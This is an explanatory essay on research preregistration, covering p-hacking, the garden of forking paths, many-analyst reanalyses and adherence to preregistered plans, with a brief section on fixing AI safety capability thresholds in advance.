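# Preregistration and the Fixing of AI Safety Thresholds in Advance

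## What preregistration is and where it came from

Preregistration is the practice of writing down a study's hypotheses, methods and analyses in a time-stamped record before anyone sees the results. It is meant to keep researchers from adjusting the test to fit the results. Medical researchers began using it widely after 2000, and psychologists followed about a decade later.

Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2017) recall in *Psychology's Renaissance* how they once used two real experiments to produce statistically significant evidence that listening to a song can change a person's age. One experiment seemed to show that hearing the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people younger. The three psychologists wanted to show how easily false results can arise without inventing data. They tried several analyses and reported the ones that gave the result they were after, a practice they later named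 p-hacking. If they had settled on a single analysis beforehand, chance would have produced such a result only about one time in twenty.

The researchers in that demonstration disclosed what they had done, but in ordinary research a reader usually cannot tell whether an analysis was chosen after the results were seen. *Preregistration*, a textbook chapter, describes a trial of a free app meant to help parents do mathematics with their children at bedtime. Berkowitz and colleagues randomly assigned families to use either the mathematics app or a reading app for a school year, and reported in 2015 that children in families who used the mathematics app often made larger gains. Their main figure split the families by how much they had used the app. When another researcher, Frank, used the open data to compare the two groups as assigned, he found no significant effect. The team may have always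 meant to split the families by use, or may have decided to after the simpler comparison disappointed them. Nobody outside the team can know, but a plan filed before the trial would have let readers check.

*The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues) defines preregistration as committing to the steps of an analysis without advance knowledge of the outcomes. Researchers usually do this by posting the plan to an independent registry, which preserves it and lets others find it, sometimes after a delay. The plan need not cover everything. The choices it leaves open remain researcher degrees of freedom, which are defensible choices in collecting, analysing and reporting data that can change a result, but readers can see which choices were left open.

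### The statistics behind it

Most of the studies in question use a significance test. The researcher assumes there is no effect (the null hypothesis) and calculates the p-value, which is how often data at least as extreme as those observed would occur if that assumption were true. Suppose someone tosses a coin 20 times to test whether it is biased and gets 15 heads. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 4% of the time, so p is about .04. With 14 heads, p would be about .12. By convention, researchers in psychology and many other fields commonly call a result statistically significant when p is below .05.

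A researcher who tests only effects that do not exist, with one test for each, will therefore still get a significant result about 5% of the time. Such a result is a false positive. The 5% applies only when each effect is tested once. Someone who runs 20 independent tests of effects that do not exist has a 64% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95²⁰), which is why Nosek and colleagues insist that a p-value means little to a reader who does not know how many tests were run. The chance that a finding is wrong also depends on how plausible the effect was beforehand and on the power of the study, so a p-value of .04 does not mean that the finding has a 4% chance of being wrong.

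Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real effect. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, twenty tosses will detect this heavy bias at the .05 level only about 42% of the time, whereas a hundred tosses will detect it about 98% of the time. Larger samples increase power, and small effects need much larger samples than most people expect. Methodologists had been telling psychologists since the 1960s that their samples were too small. With such small samples, most published studies should have failed, yet Nelson and colleagues point out that the vast majority of published findings were significant. The usual explanation was that failed studies went unpublished. Nelson and colleagues think most of them were published after researchers p-hacked them into significance.

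A confirmatory analysis tests a claim fixed in advance, while an exploratory one looks for new claims in the data. A biomedical researcher might predict that a treatment "will improve health", measure five health outcomes, find that one of them improved and decide that this was the outcome that mattered. If the treatment does nothing and the five outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one will reach significance at the 5% level is about 23%. The researcher may sincerely remember having expected that improvement, since people tend to find a result predictable once they know it. Noticing the improvement is fine, but the data that suggested the idea cannot also test it, so a test needs new data. Nosek and colleagues add that preregistration does not favour either kind of analysis and serves only to make clear which is which.

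### From de Groot to the registries

This reasoning dates back at least to 1956, when the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot published an article later translated into English as *The meaning of "significance" for different types of research* (De Groot, 2014). He allowed researchers to run statistical tests on exploratory work provided they understood that such tests "do not have evidential impact". For real tests he wanted precise hypotheses and a procedure registered in advance. Zwaan (2014), in *Back to the Future*, quotes his reason, which was that a researcher who tries to extract from the material what is in it will necessarily extract "also what is accidentally in it". De Groot remarked that this conclusion was not new. Zwaan, who accepted the translation as editor of *Acta Psychologica*, reports the translators' finding that other scholars had cited the original only twice in almost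 sixty years.

The first journal known to have adopted the idea was in parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities, where critics had long questioned researchers' methods. In his inaugural lecture of 1974, Martin Johnson, a professor of parapsychology at Utrecht, proposed that experimenters write most of the paper before doing the study, leaving blanks for the data, and begin only once an editor had promised to publish it whatever the results. As Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019) describe in *Registered reports*, Johnson and his colleague Sybo Schouten founded the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, which from 1976 had a stated policy of accepting or rejecting manuscripts before data collection, so as not to become "a graveyard for all 'unsuccessful' studies". The policy lasted about 17 years. The journal gave priority to papers submitted this way but also accepted others. As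 far as Wiseman and colleagues know, the editors did not keep the original submissions, so nobody can now check how closely the experimenters followed them. Several mainstream psychologists had suggested similar schemes, one as early as 1966, but psychology journals did not adopt them at the time.

In medicine, the first registries, in the 1960s, helped researchers recruit patients. Medical researchers began building registries for a different purpose in the mid-1980s, because trials that found nothing were going unreported. If a registry lists every trial at its start, people can see which results are missing. The National Library of Medicine's *ClinicalTrials.gov registered studies line graph* marks the later steps in the United States: a federal law in 1997, the launch of the ClinicalTrials.gov registry in 2000, and another law in 2007. According to the trade publication Applied Clinical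 Trials, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors also began requiring registration as a condition of publication in September 2005.

Psychology's turn came with the replication crisis. In 2011 a leading journal published nine experiments by the social psychologist Daryl Bem that appeared to show people responding to events that had not yet happened. Few readers believed it, but they found it disturbing because Bem was a respected scientist whose methods looked much like everyone else's. That same year Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn published the article with the song. In a survey published soon after, about 65% of the psychologists questioned admitted to having left out a dependent variable (one of the outcomes they had measured) when reporting a study. In the same period Diederik Stapel, a prominent Dutch social psychologist, confessed to decades of fabricating data, and investigators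 found questionable methods even in the studies he had not made up.

The best-known measurement of the problem came from the Open Science Collaboration, a group of laboratories that repeated published psychology studies and reported the results in 2015. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports that 97% of the original studies had statistically significant results, compared with 36% of the replications, and that the effects in the replications were about half as large. Similar projects in experimental economics also found that many results failed to replicate and that effects shrank. The 36% is not an estimate of how many original findings were true, because a replication with 80% power misses a real effect one time in five, and a replication may differ from the original in ways that matter. The smaller effects are harder to attribute to bad luck, and are what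 one would expect if journals had mostly published studies in which chance exaggerated the effect. Nelson and colleagues dislike the word "crisis" for these years. In their view, the real crisis was the preceding decades, when nobody could tell sound findings from unsound ones and few people worried about it.

The Open Science Framework, an online platform where researchers can file study plans, opened in 2012. That same year, Jim Kennedy and Caroline Watt set up a parapsychology registry at the University of Edinburgh, where administrators review each confirmatory plan before accepting it. In 2013, at the urging of the psychologist Chris Chambers, *Cortex* became the first psychology journal to offer registered reports, in which reviewers assess a study's plan and the journal accepts the article in principle before the results exist. The format revived Johnson's idea, though most of its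 new advocates had apparently not heard of him. By 2018 more than a hundred journals offered registered reports. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) collects several comparisons of preregistered and ordinary studies, most of which found fewer positive results among the preregistered ones.

The registries have grown very large. ClinicalTrials.gov listed 492,685 studies in April 2024, according to its page *Trends, Charts, and Maps* (2024), and 593,334 on July 10, 2026, according to the trade site MedDeviceGuide (2026), an increase of roughly 3,800 a month. The Center for Open Science, the nonprofit that runs the Open Science Framework, reports more than 100,000 registrations on the platform in an undated announcement, so the present number is probably higher. Some of these are snapshots of finished work, stored before peer review, rather than preregistrations. These counts also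 don't measure how detailed the plans are or whether researchers followed them.

### Thresholds for AI systems

Companies that build the most capable AI models face a decision that in some ways resembles the one at the end of an experiment. Before releasing a model, they run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether it can do something that would enable severe harm, such as guiding an untrained person through making a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. The results depend partly on elicitation, the testers' effort to get the model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra training or computing time. Several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have published a frontier safety policy, a document that specifies the safeguards each capability calls for. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which such a policy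 requires stronger safeguards.

A preregistered clinical trial often states in advance what result will count as success, because the people running the trial want it to succeed. AI developers have a similar incentive when they test a model against a safety threshold. A model that stays below the threshold can go on sale sooner and with fewer restrictions, and the testers make many choices about prompts, scoring and effort that could affect the result. If the threshold is written down beforehand, outsiders can check the eventual decision against it. Vaccaro already urges preregistration for behavioural experiments on AI agents, a related kind of work in which trying another version of a test takes seconds and costs pennies. Her template asks researchers to state the decision rule for interpreting a result before they collect any data.

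But the resemblance has limits, and people disagree about how much they matter. A hypothesis test produces a claim that other researchers can later overturn, while releasing a model may have consequences that nobody can reverse. The developer usually writes the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and keeps the power to revise the policy. It may also have written the threshold long before anyone knew what the model would be like, so holding to it could mean ignoring something important that the tests revealed. Should the criteria for calling an AI system safe enough be fixed before the results are in, and then bind the people who fixed them? The answer depends partly on how well advance plans have worked in the fields that tried them, and partly on whether a safety decision is enough like a hypothesis test for that experience to apply.

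## How flexible analysis produces false findings

A researcher who runs only one test can still produce too many false positives. Gelman and Loken (2013) made this argument in *The garden of forking paths* because they had come to regret the common use of the terms "fishing" and "p-hacking". Researchers who knew they had run only one analysis heard those terms and concluded that the problem did not apply to them.

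Gelman and Loken distinguish four procedures. In their notation, y is the data and T is the test statistic, the number a test computes from the data and turns into a p-value. φ is all the choices that go into a test, such as which participants to leave out, how to code their answers, which variables to control for and which groups to compare.

1. T(y): only one test is possible, and the researcher runs it.
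2. T(y; φ): many tests are possible, but the researcher chooses φ before seeing the data, for instance in a preregistration.
3. T(y; φ(y)): the researcher runs a single test, but φ depends on y, so different data would have led to a different test.
4. T(y; φ_best(y)): the researcher runs the test with many versions of φ and reports the best result.

Running many versions of an analysis and reporting the best is p-hacking. Gelman and Loken think most researchers instead run one analysis but let the data influence which one, a problem they call the garden of forking paths. When critics complain of multiple tests, these researchers truthfully answer that they ran one, as if that meant they had chosen it before seeing the data. In the disputes Gelman and Loken describe, the researchers said they had picked one analysis for the data they saw, and never claimed to have settled every detail beforehand.

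### One test, many possible tests

Gelman and Loken imagine a researcher who thinks that context affects how well people do mathematics, and predicts that Democrats will do better on problems about health care and Republicans on problems about the military. The researcher gives a short test to members of both parties and records their sex and other details. The theory would allow the pattern to appear in only one sex. The researcher could explain a pattern found only among men by saying that men are more ideological, or one found only among women by saying that women may be more sensitive to context. The researcher also has to decide which points on a seven-point scale of party identification count as Democrat, and what to do with independents.

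Two of these paths are enough to show the problem. Suppose that context makes no difference, that the study has equal numbers of men and women, and that their scores vary equally. If the study were repeated 10,000 times, the predicted pattern would reach significance by chance among the men in about 500 repetitions and among the women in about 500. Both would happen in about 25, so about 975 repetitions would contain at least one significant result. A researcher who decided beforehand to test the men would get a false positive in about 500, or 5%.

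A less careful researcher first looks at the averages, notices whether the pattern is stronger among the men or the women, and tests only that group. The researcher still runs only one test per study, but the group with the stronger pattern also has the smaller p-value, so the test gives a significant result in all 975 studies. The false-positive rate is 9.75%, the same as if the researcher had tested both groups and reported the better result.

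Nothing looks wrong in any one of those studies, because the researcher sees one set of data and makes the choice that the theory and the data seem to call for. Gelman later called this "multiple potential testing" in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, a reply to an economics student who had mistaken the mathematics example for ordinary multiple testing. The harm depends on how closely the choice follows the result. If the researcher had tossed a coin to decide between men and women, the false-positive rate would have stayed at 5%.

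A p-value depends on data that did not occur, so it matters which tests researchers would have run on other data, even if they never ran them. Gelman and Loken admit that this reasoning is somewhat paradoxical, but a well-known example in statistics illustrates it. Suppose someone suspects that a coin favours heads and reports nine heads and three tails. If they planned to toss the coin twelve times, a fair coin would give at least nine heads 7.3% of the time. If they planned to keep tossing until the third tail, a fair coin would give at least nine heads only 3.3% of the time. The tosses are the same in both cases, and the p-values differ only because of what the person would have done if the coin had landed differently.

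### How fast the errors add up

If researchers run k independent tests for effects that do not exist, each at significance level α, the chance of no false positives is (1 − α)^k, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − α)^k. At the 5% level, that chance is 9.75% for two tests, 34% for eight and 64% for twenty.

Real analyses are seldom independent, because they use the same people and often the same answers. Someone who compares two groups with and without a few extreme scores is running nearly the same test twice, so the second test adds little to the chance of error. For most ordinary analyses, the formula therefore gives an upper limit on that chance rather than an estimate. The value of k is also uncertain, because nobody can list every analysis that a researcher would have found reasonable.

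Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, used simulation to measure how often flexible analysis produces false findings. For each situation, they had a computer draw 15,000 random samples with no real effect, typically with 20 observations in each of two conditions. They then counted how often at least one of the available analyses gave p < .05.

| What the researcher is free to do | False positives |
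|---|---|
| Use either of two related outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per condition if the first 20 show nothing | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or look for an effect that differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| Choose the outcome and add observations | 14.4% |
| Choose the outcome, add observations and use gender | 30.9% |
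| All four | 60.7% |

Having several tests to choose from raises the false-positive rate less when the tests overlap. With two outcome measures, the researcher has three tests to choose from. The false-positive rate would be 14.3% if these tests were independent, but because they overlap it is 9.5%. Even so, all four freedoms together raise the rate to 60.7%, about the same as 18 independent tests would. Requiring p < .01 lowers it only to 21.5%.

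Many researchers thought that adding data was harmless, and about 70% of the behavioural scientists in one survey admitted to looking at their results before deciding whether to stop collecting data. Simmons and colleagues found that the more often researchers test their data as they collect it, the more likely they are to get a false positive. If there is no real effect, a researcher who starts with 10 observations per condition, tests again after each further one and gives up at 50 will still find a significant effect 22% of the time.

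The 60.7% applies to a researcher who studies an effect that does not exist, tries everything on the list and reports any success, so it is not an estimate of how many published findings are false. But the simulations left out several common freedoms, such as dropping participants or choosing among more than two outcomes, which could raise the rate further.

The experiment that seemed to make people younger used most of these freedoms with data from real students. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) later recalled that they wanted a hypothesis no psychologist would believe, and that it was hard to find one because psychologists were ready to believe so much. The first version of their report reads like an ordinary short article. Twenty undergraduates listened either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to "Kalimba", an instrumental that came free with Windows 7, and then gave their date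 of birth and their father's age. After adjusting for father's age, the researchers found that the Beatles listeners were nearly a year and a half younger (20.1 years against 21.5, p = .040).

Every sentence of that report was true, but it left out details that the article gives in a full version alongside it. The study had 34 students, including a third group who listened to a children's song called "Hot Potato". The researchers checked the results after roughly every ten participants, with no rule for when to stop. They also asked the students many questions, including how old they felt, whether they would enjoy eating at a diner, what the square root of 100 was and which of four Canadian quarterbacks had won an award, so father's age was one of many variables they could have adjusted for. Without that adjustment, the difference between the groups shrank to about a year, with p = .33. The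 students in the Beatles group happened to be slightly younger, and adjusting for father's age made the difference statistically significant.

### Why honest researchers go wrong

Simmons and colleagues used flexible analysis knowingly, but they believe that most researchers who do so don't realize it. They blame a combination of ambiguity about the right analysis and the wish for a significant result. To show this ambiguity, they reviewed about 30 articles in *Psychological Science* to see how researchers handle reaction times that are too fast or too slow to be genuine. Some researchers discarded responses under 100 milliseconds, and others used cutoffs of 150, 200 or 300. The limits for slow responses ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds, and some researchers used percentages or standard deviations instead. None of these rules is wrong, so a researcher can defend any of them.

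Suppose that a researcher uses the 200-millisecond rule and gets p = .08. Disappointed, the researcher looks again. Some participants may have been guessing, and a respected article did use 300 milliseconds. With that rule p is .04, and the matter seems settled. If the first analysis had given .04, the researcher would probably never have wondered about guessing. Both rules have good arguments behind them, but the researcher looks for the argument that supports the wanted result and finds it persuasive. People who test AI models can do the same with the wording of a prompt. Simmons and colleagues cite a large psychological literature on how good people are at reaching justifiable conclusions that also suit them.

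Gelman and Loken repeat a point by Humphreys and two co-authors about a researcher who has several reasonable measures, only one of which gives a significant result. The researcher may correctly infer that this measure is probably the least noisy, but drawing conclusions from it alone is a mistake.

Even a clear theory leaves open how to analyse the data. In 2013 *Psychological Science* published two studies on the menstrual cycle and women's behaviour. Beall and Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink, while Durante and colleagues reported that ovulation moved single women towards Barack Obama and women in committed relationships towards Mitt Romney. Beall and Tracy counted days 6 to 14 as fertile and compared them with all other days. Durante and colleagues compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and excluded the rest. When critics questioned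 Beall and Tracy's choice of days, they replied that it was standard practice in the field.

Beall and Tracy also objected that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, drawn from earlier work. Gelman and Loken accepted this but still rejected the p-value. The hypothesis allowed for an effect with red, pink or both combined, and it left open which days to compare. If many women had worn red in the first days of the cycle, Beall and Tracy could have adopted the other team's comparison and truthfully said they were following the literature.

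If researchers would have chosen a different analysis had the data been different, they cannot claim that chance alone would produce a result like theirs less than 5% of the time. Some might accept this and reply that a paper should report what they found, whatever they would have reported otherwise. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with this reply, but without a valid p-value the finding is only an observation to test on new data. They cite Nosek, Spies and Motyl, who found a large and significant link between political attitudes and performance on a perceptual task. Before publishing it, Nosek and his colleagues collected a new sample and fixed the analysis in advance. The second study had a better than 99% chance of detecting the effect if the first estimate was right, but it gave p = .59.

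### The same data in many hands

Arguments about forking paths rely on guesses about what a researcher would have done in other circumstances. Several research groups have replaced part of that guesswork with experiments that give many analysts the same data and the same question.

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data on 2,053 players from the top men's football divisions of England, Germany, France and Spain, and asked whether referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction, and nine found no significant effect. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means that skin tone made no difference. The median was 1.31, meaning that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players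 than for the lightest. The two highest estimates were very imprecise, and the other 27 lay between 0.89 and 1.71.

The teams disagreed most visibly about what to control for, using 21 different combinations of variables such as the player's position, height or club. They had commented on one another's methods before settling their own, which should have made those methods more similar. Neither their expertise nor their beliefs about referees readily explained the differences.

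Critics have since offered other explanations for the spread in results. Rohrer, Davey Smith and Munafò (2025), in *What can be learned when multiple analysts arrive at different estimates*, repeat the complaint that the question was vague. Some teams apparently asked whether dark-skinned players simply get more red cards, while others asked whether referees are biased against them, which calls for different control variables. Kowall and colleagues (2025), in *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, mention one reanalysis that identified four readings of the question and another that found more similar results among the analyses that other analysts trusted more. Some of the spread may therefore come from weaker analyses or different questions. But published papers often start from questions just as vague, and readers seldom learn how another team would have understood them.

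Brain imaging offers even more choices, because analysts have to clean and align the scans before they can test anything. In 2020 Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues published a study in which 70 teams analysed scans of 108 people making risky decisions. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* describes how each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether a particular brain region showed significant activity. A commentary, *The Failure of Blobology*, lists the share of teams that said yes to each question. The share was 84% for one question and as low as 6% for others, so the teams mostly agreed on these. But on five questions, between about a fifth and two-fifths of teams said yes, so the finding readers saw would have depended on which team wrote the paper.

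Teams analyzing the same data can find significant effects in opposite directions. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau and colleagues had 71 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. About a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest were not significant. The teams' competence and prior preferences did not explain these differences.

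The organisers of projects in which many analysts study the same data may have picked questions that leave unusual room for choice in the analysis. To get a more representative result, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, drew a random sample, stratified by field, of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. They took one claim from each study and had at least five people independently reanalyse the original data. The 457 analysts produced 504 reanalyses, of which 74% reached the same conclusion as the original paper, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.

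All the reanalysts agreed with the original conclusion for only 34 of the 100 claims. Unanimity is a demanding standard, though. If each of five analysts had an 80% chance of agreeing with a paper, all five would agree only a third of the time. Conclusions from experiments held up better than those from observational studies, as one would expect if experiments leave analysts fewer choices. Aczel and colleagues left out studies whose data they could not get or whose results they could not reproduce with the original method, so the literature as a whole may be less robust than their sample. But some of the disagreement may come from poor reanalyses.

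These experiments measure how much room analysts have for choice, but they do not directly measure how much researchers exploit it, since most of the analysts had little reason to want a particular answer. Aczel and colleagues did find one sign of exploitation. The median effect fell from 0.43 standard deviations in the original papers to 0.35 in the reanalyses. If the original researchers had chosen among defensible analyses without regard to the result, their estimates should have been too low about as often as too high. The gap is consistent with the original researchers favouring larger effects, although the reanalysts may instead have favoured smaller ones.

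### Rubin's objection

The psychologist Mark Rubin rejects counting tests that nobody ran. In *An Evaluation of Four Solutions to the Forking Paths Problem*, Rubin (2017) traces the forking-paths problem to the approach of the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who defined error rates over an imagined long run of repetitions of a study. If a researcher transforms the scores because they are skewed, the long run also includes repetitions where the scores are not skewed and the researcher leaves them alone, so it contains two tests. Rubin calculates that three such forks make eight possible tests and raise the false-positive rate to 33.66%. That figure is too high for his example because it assumes that the tests are independent and that the researcher always ends up on a significant path if there is one, but a rule about skewness need not favour significant results.

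Rubin's main point, which does not depend on the figure, is that some statisticians base their conclusions on the test the researcher actually ran and the sample actually drawn. They include followers of Ronald Fisher, who read a p-value as a measure of evidence in one particular study, and Bayesians, who calculate how probable a hypothesis is given the data. For them, the other paths the analysis could have taken do not matter. Rubin compares worrying about those paths to making a choice in our universe and then having to account for the choices made in alternative universes.

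Rubin (2023) later extended the argument to open p-hacking, maintaining that even this does not usually inflate error rates. Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, imagines a researcher who tests 20 hypotheses, finds that only the thirteenth is significant and reports that one alone. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, whose "error statistical" view he opposes, would say that the real procedure was a search through 20 tests with an error rate of up to 64%. Rubin answers that the 64% applies to the claim that at least one of the 20 effects exists, which the researcher did not make. He argues that the researcher made a claim only about the thirteenth hypothesis and had one chance to be wrong about it, so the error rate is 5%. Rubin accepts that p-hacking is a bias and that hiding the other 19 results may mislead readers about the theory, but he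 denies that it changes the error rate of the reported test.

Rubin is right that each test of a nonexistent effect has a 5% chance of producing a false positive, but readers usually want to know how easily a published result could have come about if there were no effect. That depends partly on the tests that went unreported. Suppose 1,000 researchers each test 20 effects that do not exist and publish whatever is significant. About 640 of them will have something to publish, and all of it will be false. If each had tested a single hypothesis fixed in advance, only about 50 would have had anything to publish.

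Rubin's defence is also weaker when the tests all bear on one claim. The researchers who used the Beatles song had one hypothesis about age and several chances to confirm it, since they could test it with or without adjusting for fathers' age. In his 2017 paper, Rubin accepted that repeated tests of the same hypothesis need a correction.

Bayesian methods do not make the other paths irrelevant either, according to Gelman and Loken, who are sympathetic to such methods. In one of Daryl Bem's experiments on seeing the future, participants guessed the position of erotic pictures correctly 53.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A Bayesian who started by treating every possible success rate as equally likely would conclude that there was a more than 99% probability that the true rate was above 50%. Gelman and Loken object that this starting point ignores a long record of failed attempts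 to demonstrate such powers. They add that a proper Bayesian analysis has to use all the data, including comparisons that Bem did not highlight, such as the results for the other pictures.

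## What a plan made in advance fixes, and how plans fail

A plan closes off the forking paths only if it is detailed enough to leave the researcher no choices. *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies* (Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2016) lists 34 points at which a psychologist usually has a choice: two in forming the hypothesis, seven in designing the study, four in collecting the data, fifteen in analysing them and six in reporting the results. Wicherts and colleagues want a plan to be specific, describing every step from hypothesis to report, and precise, so that each step has only one interpretation. They also want it to be exhaustive, which mostly depends on using the word "only". A researcher who promises to test hypothesis A can still test hypothesis B as well, unless the plan says that only A will be tested.

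### The parts of a plan

Researchers testing whether a short walk helps people remember things might randomly assign students to walk or sit for ten minutes, give them 40 words to learn, and then ask them to write down as many as they can. Each part of the plan could be vague or precise.

| Part of the plan | Vague entry | Precise entry |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Walking affects memory. | Students who walk will recall more words, on average, than students who sit. |
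| Sample size and stopping rule | We will recruit at least 50 students. | We will stop when 100 students in each group have given usable data, and will not compare the groups before then. |
| Exclusions | We will remove careless participants and outliers. | We will exclude and replace only students who leave early or admit to having copied the words down. We will keep every other score, however extreme. |
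| Outcome measure | Memory performance. | The number of listed words a student writes down in five minutes, ignoring spelling mistakes. The scorer will not know who walked. |
| Test | We will compare the groups, controlling for relevant variables. | We will run only a two-sided t-test on the two averages, at the .05 level, with no control variables. |
| Result that counts against the hypothesis | We will interpret the results in light of the theory. | If the 95% confidence interval for the walkers' advantage lies wholly below two words, we will conclude that walking does not help by as much as two words. |

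A difference in either direction would fit the vague hypothesis. If the walkers remembered less, the researchers could say that exercise had tired them. The precise entry prevents this by stating a direction. It also names the two variables, which makes it harder for the researchers to explore the data without a hypothesis and then present whatever they find as a prediction.

A sample size of "at least 50" lets the researchers check the results at 50 and continue if they are disappointed, which raises the false-positive rate. The checklist also warns against plans that leave room for several small studies, since a researcher can report whichever one worked. It also warns against choosing a sample size without calculating power, the chance of detecting a true effect. In the walking study, if students' scores have a standard deviation of five words, 100 students per group give an 80% chance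 of detecting a true advantage of two words.

The entry on exclusions sets the rules for handling outliers, missing data and students who did not follow the instructions. Without it, the researchers could see that a walker recalled only three words, decide that the student had not been trying, and exclude the result.

Wicherts and colleagues distinguish several freedoms in choosing an outcome. Researchers can measure the same thing in several ways, measure other things that could become the main outcome, or try different ways of scoring the chosen measure. Naming only the questionnaire in the plan does not prevent the last of these, because researchers can still combine the answers in many ways. A scorer who doesn't know who walked can't correct or discard data knowing which group will benefit.

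Researchers can also handle control variables in many ways. A researcher who has recorded age can ignore it, adjust for it, or split people into two or three age groups at almost any cutoff. Adding a third group of students who run would create seven possible comparisons: all three groups, any two of them, or any two combined and compared with the third. Wicherts and colleagues recommend writing the analysis code beforehand and running it once.

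The last entry in the table has no exact counterpart on the checklist. The closest item is the choice of inference criteria, such as the significance level. A result that misses significance is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the study may have missed a real effect. The plan therefore uses a confidence interval, a range of values for the true difference that are reasonably compatible with the data. With 100 students per group, the interval extends about 1.4 words on either side of the observed difference. The result will support the hypothesis if the walkers recall at least 1.4 more words, and will count against a two-word benefit if their advantage is less than about 0.6. Anything in between is inconclusive. If walking does nothing, the study has about an 80% chance of counting against a two-word benefit. Because these rules are written down in advance, the researchers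 cannot easily present an advantage of half a word as a promising trend.

A plan cannot remove every freedom in reporting. Researchers can still hide a failed study, misreport a p-value or leave out that they had a plan. Other people can catch some of this by comparing the paper with the plan.

### Plans too vague to bind

Real plans are usually closer to the vague column. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* (Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2020) compared two preregistration forms on the Open Science Framework. The unstructured form gave little guidance. The structured form had 26 questions with detailed instructions, and researchers used it to enter a contest with 1,000 prizes of $1,000. Staff at the Center for Open Science checked the contest entries for completeness but not for quality.

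Bakker and colleagues scored 53 unstructured and 52 structured plans on 29 of the 34 freedoms. A plan got 0 for leaving a choice open, 1 for restricting it somewhat, 2 for settling it and 3 for also ruling out any alternative. The median score was 0.57 for the unstructured plans and 0.81 for the structured ones, and the best plan averaged only 1.47. A randomly chosen structured plan would score higher than a randomly chosen unstructured one about three times in four. Some of the gaps between the two kinds were much larger than the difference between the medians.

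| Choice left entirely open | Unstructured plans | Structured plans |
|---|---|---|
| How to handle outliers | 85% | 58% |
| How to handle missing data | 81% | 29% |
| When to stop collecting data | 57% | 35% |
| Which statistical model to use | 38% | 2% |
| What will count as a significant result | 85% | 2% |

Two people reading the same plan agreed only 14% of the time on how many hypotheses it contained. Without that number, readers cannot tell how many tests the researchers should have reported.

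The scoring was strict enough that every plan got 0 for ruling out a switch to another main outcome, because no researcher had explicitly promised not to switch. Many probably thought they didn't need to. Researchers also chose their own form, so those who filled in the longer, structured one may have been more careful to begin with, and they could win a prize. But the structured form did best on the choices its questions specifically covered, which suggests that the questions helped. Researchers can now find forms for many kinds of study, including Vaccaro's for experiments on AI agents.

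### Departures that nobody mentions

A detailed plan helps readers only if the researchers follow it or admit that they did not. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked the first articles in *Psychological Science* to carry a preregistration badge, published between February 2015 and November 2017. The 23 articles had 38 plans. Claesen and colleagues excluded 11, four because they could not tell which document was the final plan and seven because the plan lacked basic details, most often the statistical analysis.

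Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every deviation. The other 24 contained at least one deviation that the authors had not fully disclosed. These deviations affected the analysis in 13 studies, the exclusions in 12 and the sample size in five.

Many of the deviations were small, and Claesen and colleagues do not treat them as evidence of p-hacking. When they wrote to the articles' authors, some explained that a reviewer had asked for the change. Others had removed duplicate internet addresses and thought this too routine to mention. Disclosing a deviation can take little effort. One team that had planned to test 80 children simply reported that it had recruited an extra one by mistake.

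Claesen and colleagues gave authors the benefit of the doubt when a plan was too vague to compare with the article, so researchers who specified less could appear to have followed their plans more closely. They acknowledge that their sample was small and came from a time when preregistration was new to psychology.

Checks of other kinds of research have found little better adherence to plans. Claesen and colleagues cite Ofosu and Posner's study of 93 plans in economics and political science, in which more than a third of the papers did not keep to the planned hypotheses. They also cite a review of 20 gambling studies, 65% of which had undisclosed deviations. Those researchers' plans did become more specific between 2017 and 2020, and their adherence improved. *Preregistration of Psychology Meta Analyses* (2025) examined 100 preregistered meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier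 studies. All 100 deviated from their plans. The median number of deviations was nine, and the median number of undisclosed deviations was eight.

Medicine has stricter rules, and many countries legally require researchers to register trials. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested whether the rules worked at five leading journals, including *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. All five had endorsed CONSORT, guidelines that require trial reports to include every planned outcome and explain any change. The team compared all 67 trials that the journals published over six weeks in late 2015 with their protocols or registry entries from before the trials began. They counted a changed outcome as correct if the report declared the change.

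The 67 trials had 97 planned primary outcomes, which were meant to decide whether a treatment worked. Researchers correctly reported 76% of these and 55% of the 818 planned secondary outcomes. They also added 365 outcomes, more than five per trial, without declaring them as new. Goldacre and colleagues judged that 58 of the trials needed a correction and wrote to the journals about each one. The journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received, while *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20 after an average delay of 150 days. Some editors seemed not to realise that the guidelines allow researchers to change outcomes as long as they declare it.

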